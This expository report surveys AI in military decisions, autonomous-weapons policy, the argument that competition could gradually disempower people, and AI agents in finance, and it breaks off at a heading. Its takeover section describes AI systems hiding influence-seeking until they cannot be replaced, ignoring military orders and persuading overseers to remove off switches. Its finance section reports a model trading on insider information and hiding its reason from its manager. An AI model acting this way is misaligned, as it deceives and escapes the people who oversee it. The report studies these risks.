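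None of these experiments shows what would happen in a real government, where advisers argue, leaders can ignore a recommendation and everyone knows that the deaths would be real. But a model without launch authority can still influence a decision by summarising intelligence or drafting the list of options, because a leader may never see what it left out.

### National policies and UN talks

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The version issued in January 2023 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. The word "appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the "positive human control"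 that Hawley criticised.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of checking compliance. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still counted the United States and China among the seven nuclear-armed states, out of nine, that had made such a commitment in some form. Israel and North Korea had not. The commitments cover only the final decision, so they don't prevent a government from using AI to interpret a warning or propose a response.

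Talks on a treaty on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of an agreement but did not decide whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

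About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a proposal. On 21 November 2026 its members agreed to spend two years developing an agreement and left its legal status open (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty mandate*, 2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

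The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reported that Ukraine was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a binding agreement. A country at war has more reason than most to want faster weapons, but like a firm in the two-firm game, it may welcome a rule that also binds its rival. The opposition of major arms producers matters more than Ukraine's support, because a treaty without them would leave its members facing the same pressure.

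### Disputes over what developers will allow

AI developers can also set limits through their contracts. During negotiations over a $200 million contract, the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate military operations (TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*).

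Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with it. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California permanently blocked the designation, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She also noted that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology, which would have treated the company as essential (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

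On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate decision, under a different law, to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. The opinion site PJ Media, in *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), reports that the court accepted the Pentagon's worry that Claude might not perform a lawful task when commanders needed it. Anthropic's concern was also about reliability, since it feared that the model would choose the wrong target.

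A developer that keeps such limits can lose a large customer, and Anthropic warned that the designation could cost it billions. The pressure came from the Pentagon, but a buyer can apply such pressure more easily if a rival developer will accept its terms. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep its limits at least for a time, but those limits may not change what the military does, because the Pentagon may obtain the same capability elsewhere.

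### What is known about AI in targeting

Limits on fully autonomous weapons still allow systems that help people choose targets. Journalists have reported that Israel's army used two such systems in Gaza, Lavender and The Gospel, to generate lists of people and select military targets. The Romanian news site Prompt Media (2026) stresses that these systems supported target identification and should not automatically count as weapons that decide and attack by themselves. The American military continued to use Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. That account does not establish whether Claude helped choose targets.

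Public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). To judge whether human approval was a meaningful check, outsiders would need to know how long officers spent on each proposed target, what evidence they saw, how many proposals they rejected and how often the targets they approved were wrong.

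## The argument that competition could hand society's choices to AI, 1960 to 2026

When a bank, an army or a welfare office delegates one kind of decision to AI, people elsewhere can often still correct the results. Courts can order refunds, exchanges can halt trading and voters can replace governments. Some writers argue that competition could push societies to delegate the work of these institutions too, until people could no longer change course. The best-known version of this argument concerns gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society through many separate handovers to AI rather than a single takeover.

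### How the argument developed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished, when criticism no longer helped. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake. An owner who can stop a machine also has to know when to stop it. If a bottle factory runs a program for maximum output, unsold bottles could bankrupt the owner before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

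Wiener also expected armed forces to train machines on war games, since a real nuclear war might leave nobody to learn from it. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win by those rules and still destroy the country. Payne's simulated nuclear crises had a similar weakness. But these examples don't depend on pressure from rivals. Nothing forces the bottle maker, for example, to take the risk instead of choosing a slower program.

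In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A program can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages, but it can't learn in the same way whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. A program that aims only to lower reported crime may do so by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them.

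For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the systems became more complex, Christiano expects that even correcting the measures would require machine trial and error, aimed at another measurable goal. Human reasoning would slowly lose its influence over events. Many people would be getting richer, so they might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a hypothetical future driven by competition. Companies adopt software that first advises managers and then replaces them, and companies that decline fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, because they can agree a deal faster than any company run by people, and they grow into a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Regulators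 can't follow what the companies are doing. By the time people want to stop the companies, people depend on them for basic needs. The companies eventually use up resources such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch tells several versions of this story, all with the same ending. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, and banks either lose the companies' business or automate to keep it. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues no matter who carries out each step, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Fixing one AI system or closing one company would therefore achieve little while the pressure to produce remained. The shared ending illustrates this idea but isn't evidence for it, since Critch wrote all the versions.

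In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies similar reasoning to the AI systems themselves. Natural selection needs variation, some inheritance of traits, and traits that affect how widely something spreads. AI could meet all three conditions, because companies will give their systems different goals and limits and copy the ones that do well. Suppose one company tells its system not to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it may earn more, and more companies may copy it. Over many rounds of copying, systems with weaker limits could become common even if few people wanted them.

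Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because institutions depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse an order. Even harmful ideas need human followers, so an ideology that destroys its community tends to disappear with it. If AI replaced people in all these roles, institutions would have much less reason to serve them.

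Two policy works published later in 2025 raise some of the same concerns. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, lists gradual erosion among the ways people could lose control of AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that societies should build AI tools that people direct instead of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. This would stop the process before rivals had such systems to delegate to.

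### The six premises

Together, these works support an argument with six premises:

1. AI comes to make most important decisions better, faster or more cheaply than people can.
2. Firms and states that hold back lose business, wealth or security to those that don't.
3. Firms and states cut human oversight because it slows the gains.
4. They come to depend on AI, which makes it very costly to take decisions back.
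5. Companies, governments and other institutions stop needing people's work and cooperation.
6. The aims of these systems, or the results of their competition, differ from what people want.

In the catastrophic outcome, people permanently lose the ability to shape their society and may lose the means to survive. Kulveit and colleagues call the worst version absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain necessities or keep basic freedoms. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy or the state does.

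Absolute disempowerment depends most clearly on the last three premises. If premise 4 is false, people can take decisions back. If premise 5 is false, they can strike or withhold taxes. If premise 6 is false, they have little power but still get what they want. Other causes could replace premises 2 and 3, since people could also delegate for convenience, and overseers could fail because they don't understand what they see. But if there were no competitive pressure, a society that noticed the danger could slow down without losing out to others.

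| Premises that hold | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | People delegate more than they would if their rivals did not, perhaps to everyone's benefit |
| 1 to 3 | Errors last longer, but people can still change or remove the systems |
| 1 to 4 | People can't afford to take decisions back, but institutions still need them |
| 1 to 5 | People may live well but have little influence over their institutions |
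| All six | People may lose both their influence and what they need to live |

Kulveit and colleagues consider the worst outcome plausible but don't give it a probability. They quote a bolder personal estimate, published by Critch in 2024, of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. If all six premises are necessary, a 50% chance requires an average probability of about 89% for each premise, given that the earlier ones are true. At 80% each, the chance of all six is about 26%.

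### Whether AI differs from earlier automation

Past automation did not remove human authority, which is a reason to doubt premise 1. Specialists in New York lost the job of publishing prices, but people still chose what to trade and how much risk to take. Workers' share of American income has also barely changed in over a century, despite great changes in the machines they use.

Kulveit and colleagues reply, following the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to know which calculation to do. AI may increasingly do both, which would leave people without a more complex task to move to.

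Both sides expect people to keep their role while machines can do only part of the work, so the record of past automation can't settle the disagreement. Wages aren't a reliable warning either, since they rise during partial automation and collapse shortly before full automation in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include. A better test would be whether people or AI systems get the new tasks that automation creates.

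### Regulation, resistance and the cost of holding back

Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 study of competition between states, in which MacInnes and colleagues write that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". How far this is true depends on how much more effective the alternative is. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other keeps more human review and grows by 9%. After 50 years, the slower firm still accounts for 39% of their combined size. But if the automated firm grows by 20% a year and its rival by 10%, the rival's share falls to about 1%. Premise 2 therefore holds only if human involvement is a large handicap or makes customers leave quickly.

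States could also remove the pressure with a rule that binds every firm, as in the two-firm game. Critch expects countries with looser rules to attract the automated companies and grow faster, so that stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI would mostly buy time, because companies will try harder to break them as doing so becomes more profitable. This is a weakness but not a decisive one, since many states still collect taxes even though people have strong reasons to evade them.

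The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a broader criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), arguing that gradual disempowerment is too deterministic because it describes how each change reinforces the next but leaves out how people would resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better able to organise. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide process of disempowerment less likely.

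These examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. Jedlička accepts that the early revolts often had little lasting direct effect. Differences between countries protect people only if the slower countries can withstand competition from the faster ones. Jedlička also expects workers and investors who depend on AI companies to form a rival group that defends those companies, so the conflict might not slow automation at all.

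Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect AI-run surveillance and security forces to make it much harder. That expectation depends on the state no longer needing human police and soldiers, which is part of premise 5. Resistance would have a better chance while the state still needs them.

Governments can also try to limit the harm from AI without controlling which systems exist. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues expect this to become more important as training gets cheaper and more developers can afford it. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

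Bernardi and colleagues' framework has three stages: making a harmful use of AI less likely, preventing that use from causing harm, and repairing the harm afterwards. For automated lending, this might mean requiring a licence, testing a sample of decisions every week, and compensating people whom the system wrongly refused. They apply the framework to several risks, including loss of control to AI decision-makers, but offer it as a way to find ideas and make no claims about how well particular measures would work. All three stages depend on a government that still responds to its citizens.

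### Why firms might keep or cut oversight

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute premise 3. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that firms bear the consequences of their own failures and so have good reason to keep AI under control. Hendrycks expects oversight to weaken anyway. In his scenario, people check a system's output carefully at first, but after months or years without needing to correct it, they save time by no longer checking. The US Army's reliance on Patriot's automatic mode after 1991 developed in a similar way.

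A small calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose a system makes a disastrous error on one working day in 2,000, and a check that would catch it costs $1,000 a day, or $250,000 over a year of 250 working days. If an error would cost the firm $5 million, its expected loss without the check is $625,000 a year, so the check is worth keeping. But about 88% of firms would have no error in a given year, and their managers might decide the check was a waste of money.

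If other people bear $4 million of the $5 million loss, the firm's own expected loss is only $125,000. As in the two-firm game, the firm gains by ignoring the harm to others, even if it estimates the risk perfectly. Sharing records of rare failures would help managers who underestimate the risk, but it would not change this firm's decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best where firms both know the risk and bear the loss.

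Firms may also keep control without having a person review each decision. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, expect commercial pressure to deploy systems whose decisions are too fast or too hard to understand for a person to approve. It is unclear how people would oversee such systems. Firms that feared losses might add automatic limits and tests, as trading firms did. These would protect the firms' money, but nobody would be judging individual decisions.

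### How dependence could become permanent

Trading firms can disconnect a faulty program, and a government can abandon a bad algorithm, so premise 4 is not generally true today. Delegation is harder to reverse when the people who used to do the work are gone. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning skills because they expect AI to make them worthless. If this led young doctors to avoid radiology for 15 years, a hospital that found a serious fault in its software could turn it off but might not find enough radiologists to do the work. The shortage could arise even if the software had never been good enough to replace radiologists.

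Jedlička, though critical of the overall argument, also expects sunk costs, routines and the need for compatibility to make some choices hard to reverse. His main example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Britain settled its conflict over gauges with an act of Parliament in 1846. The United States had more than 20 incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. These cases show that a small early decision can last a very long time, but also that a country can replace an established system when it has a strong enough reason. Replacing a system would be harder if hospitals and power stations depended on it during the change.

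People who depend on AI also politically oppose taking decisions back from it. In one of Critch's versions, some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who rely on them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Premise 5 has the least direct evidence, because no state or economy has ever worked without people. Kulveit and colleagues rely partly on a comparison with rentier states, which can listen less to the public because they get much of their income from sources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same, and it could also use AI to replace the officials and soldiers whom even an oil-rich ruler needs.

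The comparison suggests only a risk. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive this kind of income. But Norway still depends on its people for nearly everything else, unlike the state described in premise 5.

People might keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies, or by voting for a government that taxes those companies and pays everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that taxing the companies would move the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for income while it no longer depended on them for taxes. Against relying on ownership, they cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats did not starve, however, so the example is better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

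Culture could change without much effect on incomes. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human culture might likewise flourish while AI systems produced and selected most of what people read and watched.

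Some of these changes would be measurable before they became irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. A rise in any of these would show where to look for a loss of human influence but would not prove one, since a company might delegate more and remain fully accountable.

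### Whether aligned AI would solve the problem

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it does what people want. If every company's AI were aligned with its shareholders, it is hard to see why the companies would keep producing things nobody wanted while drinking water ran out. Shareholders need water, so their AI should protect the supply. Premise 6 therefore seems to require AI that disobeys or misunderstands its owners.

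The reply is that a system can follow its instructions and still contribute to a result that nobody chose. For example, a board that meets its automated chief executive every week might switch to monthly and then yearly reports to keep up with faster rivals, even if the system warns that it will understand the board's wishes less well. As in the two-firm game, every board may do this while wishing they would all slow down. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that society can drift away from what people want even if each AI system meets its own goals.

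But capable AI might be better than people at getting out of such situations. It could negotiate with thousands of other systems at once and check whether they complied with the agreements. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests and act quickly enough to keep up with other AI systems.

The outcome then depends largely on whether the AI delegates can make enforceable agreements and on whom they represent. The pricing experiments give reason for caution, because programs that kept prices high benefited sellers at customers' expense. A person with no delegate, or a much weaker one, might do badly even if every system were perfectly loyal to its owner. Aligned AI would make the catastrophic outcome less likely, but it would not by itself protect people who had nothing to bargain with.

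### When delegation increases control

Handing over a decision can also give people more control over what happens to them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Most earlier definitions concern people's control over an AI system, whereas this one concerns their control over what they care about. Under this definition, a patient who lets a reliable program adjust her insulin gives up many small decisions but gains control over her health.

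Chin and colleagues think control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. Their means must be strong and varied enough to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the goals of the different parts must fit together. Knight Capital failed the second requirement in 2012, when its staff did not read the warning emails, could not tell which system was at fault and had no procedure for disconnecting it.

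On this view, the amount people delegate is a poor measure of how much control they have lost. Chin and colleagues add that control depends on whose goals are involved and at what level. An assistant that handles a family's bills and appointments may give the family more control over its week. But if millions of such assistants steer users towards the same few companies, voters may find it harder to control the economy. Both changes can happen at once, so evidence that users are satisfied doesn't rebut Kulveit and colleagues' concern about society as a whole.

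Under this definition, people can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. Simple systems can disrupt people's plans without having any themselves. For several minutes during the Flash Crash, prices moved in ways nobody intended, although no program was anywhere near as intelligent as a person.

### How this differs from an AI takeover

In a takeover, one or more AI systems seize power against people's wishes, perhaps after pretending to be obedient. In gradual disempowerment, people and institutions hand over the power themselves, for reasons that make sense at each step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and says that it involves many agents and has no single defining event. Developers may be able to reduce the risk of a takeover by testing a model for deception, but that test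 would not detect gradual disempowerment in a market where honest systems replaced people because customers preferred them.

Christiano describes how the two routes could combine. Training rewards systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well because people give more responsibility to systems that seem useful. Such systems could gain their positions through ordinary delegation, and they would behave well while people could still replace them. They would have less reason to cooperate once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at the same time. A war or a major cyberattack might then start the collapse, or military leaders might give an order and find that their systems ignored it.

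This combined route also requires training to produce systems that seek influence and hide that they do. Christiano says he does not know how often that would happen. Hendrycks thinks competition would favour such systems, because they could persuade their overseers to give them more freedom, or to remove an off switch by arguing that it is an unnecessary risk.

Delegation would also make a takeover easier. An AI system that already runs a power grid doesn't have to break into it, and people who no longer understand the grid are less likely to notice problems. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Christiano says the most likely dangerous scenarios are ones in which very few people understand the most important areas of activity.

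A failed takeover could have the opposite effect and frighten societies into taking decisions back while they still can. Christiano doubts they can count on such a warning. He argues that if people become good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one before a failure too large to recover from.

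## AI agents in finance, 2023 to 2026

Financial firms delegated decisions to software earlier than most organisations, and regulators regularly ask them about it, so they are a good test of whether competition forces organisations to delegate. The newest case is AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can act through tools as well as answer questions. The sell program of 2010 followed a fixed rule that someone had written. A fund manager using an agent built on a large language model could instead ask for less risk and leave the agent to read the news, choose what to sell and place the orders.

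### How much firms have delegated

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of 196 British financial firms on 26 October 2026. Of these, 105 answered detailed questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
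|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. But nearly half of the firms had an agent that acts within rules without anyone approving each case, which also counts as delegation in the sense used here. The most common agents helped with office work and programming. About 16% of firms used agents to communicate automatically with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the coming year.

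The 9% refers only to agents. The other firms may still place trades automatically, since conventional algorithms have done much of that work for two decades. But JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on its own what to trade, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026).

The new 2% is a share of firms, while the 2% in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, was a share of uses of AI, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same. If every firm had 50 uses of AI and let one of them run autonomously, the 2024 measure would give 2% and the new one 100%.

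Counting firms also does not account for their size. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of the systems that firms rated as highly important, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If one of those ten decided to let agents trade, it could matter more than if fifty small firms did.

Other surveys suggest that finance is much less cautious. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those, or about 58% of all the firms, had given them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. The gap between 58% and 2% probably comes mostly from different definitions of "autonomy", since an agent allowed to reset a password without asking is autonomous in a weak sense. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52% of respondents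 were using agents, but more than half of those were still running pilots, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

### Why firms hold back

One explanation for this restraint is that executives would have to answer for an agent's mistakes. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the FCA said it would hold executives responsible for their firms' agents under its existing rules for senior managers. Such rules can make an executive more cautious than is best for the bank's profits.

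Suppose an agent would save a bank £200,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of making an error that costs £10 million. The expected loss is £100,000 a year, so the bank gains on average by using it. The executive responsible might receive £5,000 of the savings as a bonus but face a 1% chance of losing a career worth £2 million. Her expected loss of £20,000 exceeds the bonus, so she rejects the agent. If rival banks then adopt agents, and falling behind gives her a 2% chance of losing her career, she accepts the agent even though it is no safer, because holding back now has an expected cost of £40,000.

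Firms may also not trust the technology yet. JPMorgan planned in 2026 to deploy agents that could run for hours, but its chief analytics officer said that longer-running ones were not ready for corporate use because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight*. Human traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*, expect to keep their jobs for a while, and gave the danger of rogue agents and the value of relationships between people among their reasons. Traders have an interest in this conclusion, but their employers' caution supports it.

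AI-specific rules explain less. Banks and insurers that met British supervisors in late 2025 broadly supported the existing approach, and firms in the 2026 survey named data protection law as their largest regulatory burden. Trading firms must test their algorithms and be able to stop them, but those rules did not prevent the earlier shift to automated trading.

Trading firms may also have little to gain from agents so far. Market makers compete in microseconds, and a language model needs seconds to work through a problem, so it can't replace their high-speed programs. It is an alternative to the analysts and fund managers who decide what to buy. Investors who hold shares for years were under the least pressure to automate, and they still lose little by deciding slowly and carefully.

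A race could still begin. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She cited measurements suggesting that the length of software tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every four months. If poor reliability is the main obstacle, such progress could soon remove it. Liability would hold firms back for longer, because improving the models wouldn't settle who pays when one fails.

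Regulators have added a little to the pressure to adopt AI. In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published guidance on AI. The FSB asks firms to consider the risks of *not* adopting AI, including "reduced competitiveness", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). GFMA (2026), which lobbies for large financial firms, had welcomed similar wording in the draft. The guidance is a much weaker push than Regulation NMS, which let trading venues ignore prices quoted by hand, but a director who wants to wait now has to answer warnings from a regulator as well as the sales department.

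### Many agents making the same choice

AI agents could destabilise markets even if none of them is badly designed. Suppose ten funds each have a 10% chance of selling their shares after an ambiguous headline. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten sell is 1 in 10 billion. If they all use the same model and it makes the same decision for each fund, the chance is 10%.

Each fund sells just as often in both cases, so a fund that tests its own agent would find nothing wrong, however careful the test. This is why Breeden argues that regulators need to ask whether each firm uses its model well and also whether anyone can observe and contain the behaviour of the whole system. *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, likewise predicts that the main risks will shift from harm within single firms to harm across the system as firms and customers delegate more.

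Portfolio insurance had the same weakness in 1987, when many funds followed similar formulas. AI agents could be less uniform because firms give them different instructions and data. In the military simulations of 2026, a model also often answered the same question differently when asked again. This inconsistency is a defect in an adviser, but it would make a market's reactions more varied. People also herd without software, so agents should be compared with human traders who read the same headlines, not with traders who decide independently.

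A shared mistake can also build up slowly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes how a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend on the wrong terms. For example, if a model underestimated how often small restaurants default, every bank using it would offer them cheap loans, and the loans would seem safe because competitors were charging similar rates. Circuit breakers would not stop the lending, because they respond to sudden price moves. The banks might discover the error only when the restaurants began to close.

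### Shared suppliers

Agents at different firms may depend on the same few companies even when their instructions have nothing in common. In the 2026 British survey, the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54%. The top three model suppliers made up 18% of those that firms named in 2022 and 44% in 2024, though the questions and respondents changed between surveys.

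Breeden recalls the faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, which disrupted many organisations at once. Such an outage is obvious, but if a supplier changed a model to be slightly more likely to sell in a falling market, the agents of hundreds of firms could change their behaviour overnight while everything appeared to work.

Many firms would find such a change hard to detect. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee AI they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for AI they had bought. For bought AI, most relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. Many described their cloud suppliers as critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. This resembles the fourth premise of the disempowerment argument, that dependence makes delegation hard to reverse, although these firms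 depend on a supplier and could still do most of the work without its agents.

### Faster runs on banks and funds

Customers can also delegate decisions to agents. An agent managing a family's savings might move them whenever another bank offers a higher interest rate, or when it reads that their bank is in trouble. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that agents could make deposits and investments move faster and leave less time to respond. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that this could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended.

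A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash because customers rarely all want their money at once. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and can pay out £2 billion immediately. If worried customers withdraw £200 million an hour, it has ten hours to borrow more or reassure them. If AI agents manage half of the deposits and move half of that money within minutes, the bank faces £2.5 billion of withdrawals, more than it can pay, before its managers have had time to meet.

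The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann make this argument more generally. In a crisis, an institution should stay in the market if it expects the others to stay, but run first if it expects them to run. AI systems can make that decision very quickly, so Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that once took days or weeks to unfold in minutes or hours. Most of the time, the same speed would make markets steadier, because AI systems that predicted calm would buy quickly after small falls.

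Their argument depends on institutions letting AI act on its conclusions, which few seem to do at present. If a bank's treasurer must approve every large transfer, the bank gets the AI's advice quickly but can't move the money until the treasurer signs off. In a panic, that delay could be very costly, so the pressure to drop the approval requirement would be strongest for the decisions that make a run dangerous.

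Some institutions have restricted access to customer accounts by other companies' agents, according to Business Quarter. This may slow a bank run and prevent fraud, but it also makes it harder for customers to switch to a better bank. Breeden separately warns against "walled gardens", in which each company's agents work only with its own services.

### Misconduct in pursuit of profit

In 2023 the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had a language model manage an imaginary company's investments. The model received a tip about a forthcoming merger, along with messages pressing it for better results. It often traded on the tip, although its instructions clearly forbade this, and then hid the real reason from its manager. The researchers had designed the situation to put pressure on the model, which is now long out of date. The test showed that a model could behave this way without being asked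 to, but did not measure how common the behaviour would be on a real trading desk.

In later work, simulated trading programs have also learned to jointly restrain their trading and to manipulate prices, and people who gave a machine a profit goal have been willing to benefit from its lies. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee warned that trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

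Laws against market abuse often depend on intent. Navinder Singh Sarao had commissioned a program to cancel his orders, so prosecutors could show that he meant to cancel them. If an AI agent discovers the same tactic on its own, its owner may have intended only to make a profit. Regulators can still punish the firm for poor controls, as they did with Knight and Citigroup, but only if they can trace the trades. Business Quarter notes that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

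### Experiments with language-model traders

Researchers have begun to put language models into artificial markets to see whether these fears are realistic. In 2025 the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market with an order book and instructed models to trade in it as value investors, trend followers or market makers. The models kept to those roles and tended to follow their instructions even when doing so was unprofitable. The market produced some patterns familiar from real markets, including bubbles.

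The instructions firms give their AI agents may affect herding as much as the choice of model. If two funds use the same model, one to buy cheap shares and the other to follow trends, they may take opposite sides of a trade. The danger of herding would then be greatest when many firms have the same goal, such as cutting risk quickly when prices fall.

Contests with real money are more realistic but less informative. For about two and a half weeks in October and November 2025, the start-up Nof1 let six language models trade cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 each. Two made money, led by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a gain of about 22%, and the other four lost roughly 30% to 60%.

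If none of the six models had any skill and each had an even chance of making a profit, the chance that at least one would do so was 63 in 64, or over 98%. Each model had only one short run, with borrowed money that magnified every gain and loss, which is too little evidence to tell skill from luck. The large losses suggest why firms were reluctant to let models of that generation trade on their own. Because the six models came from different developers, their widely varying results are little evidence of what happens when many firms use the same model.

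None of the accounts was large enough to move prices, so the contest could not show how such traders affect a market. Studying that requires a simulation, and the Bank of England is working on one, Project Logos, with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. Its agents act as portfolio managers, and the researchers want to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. A simulation can repeat the same crash many times with different agents, which no regulator can do in a real market. But the results will depend on the mix of agents, just as results in the pricing experiments changed when trained programs were paired with new ones.

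### Rules for a single firm's agents

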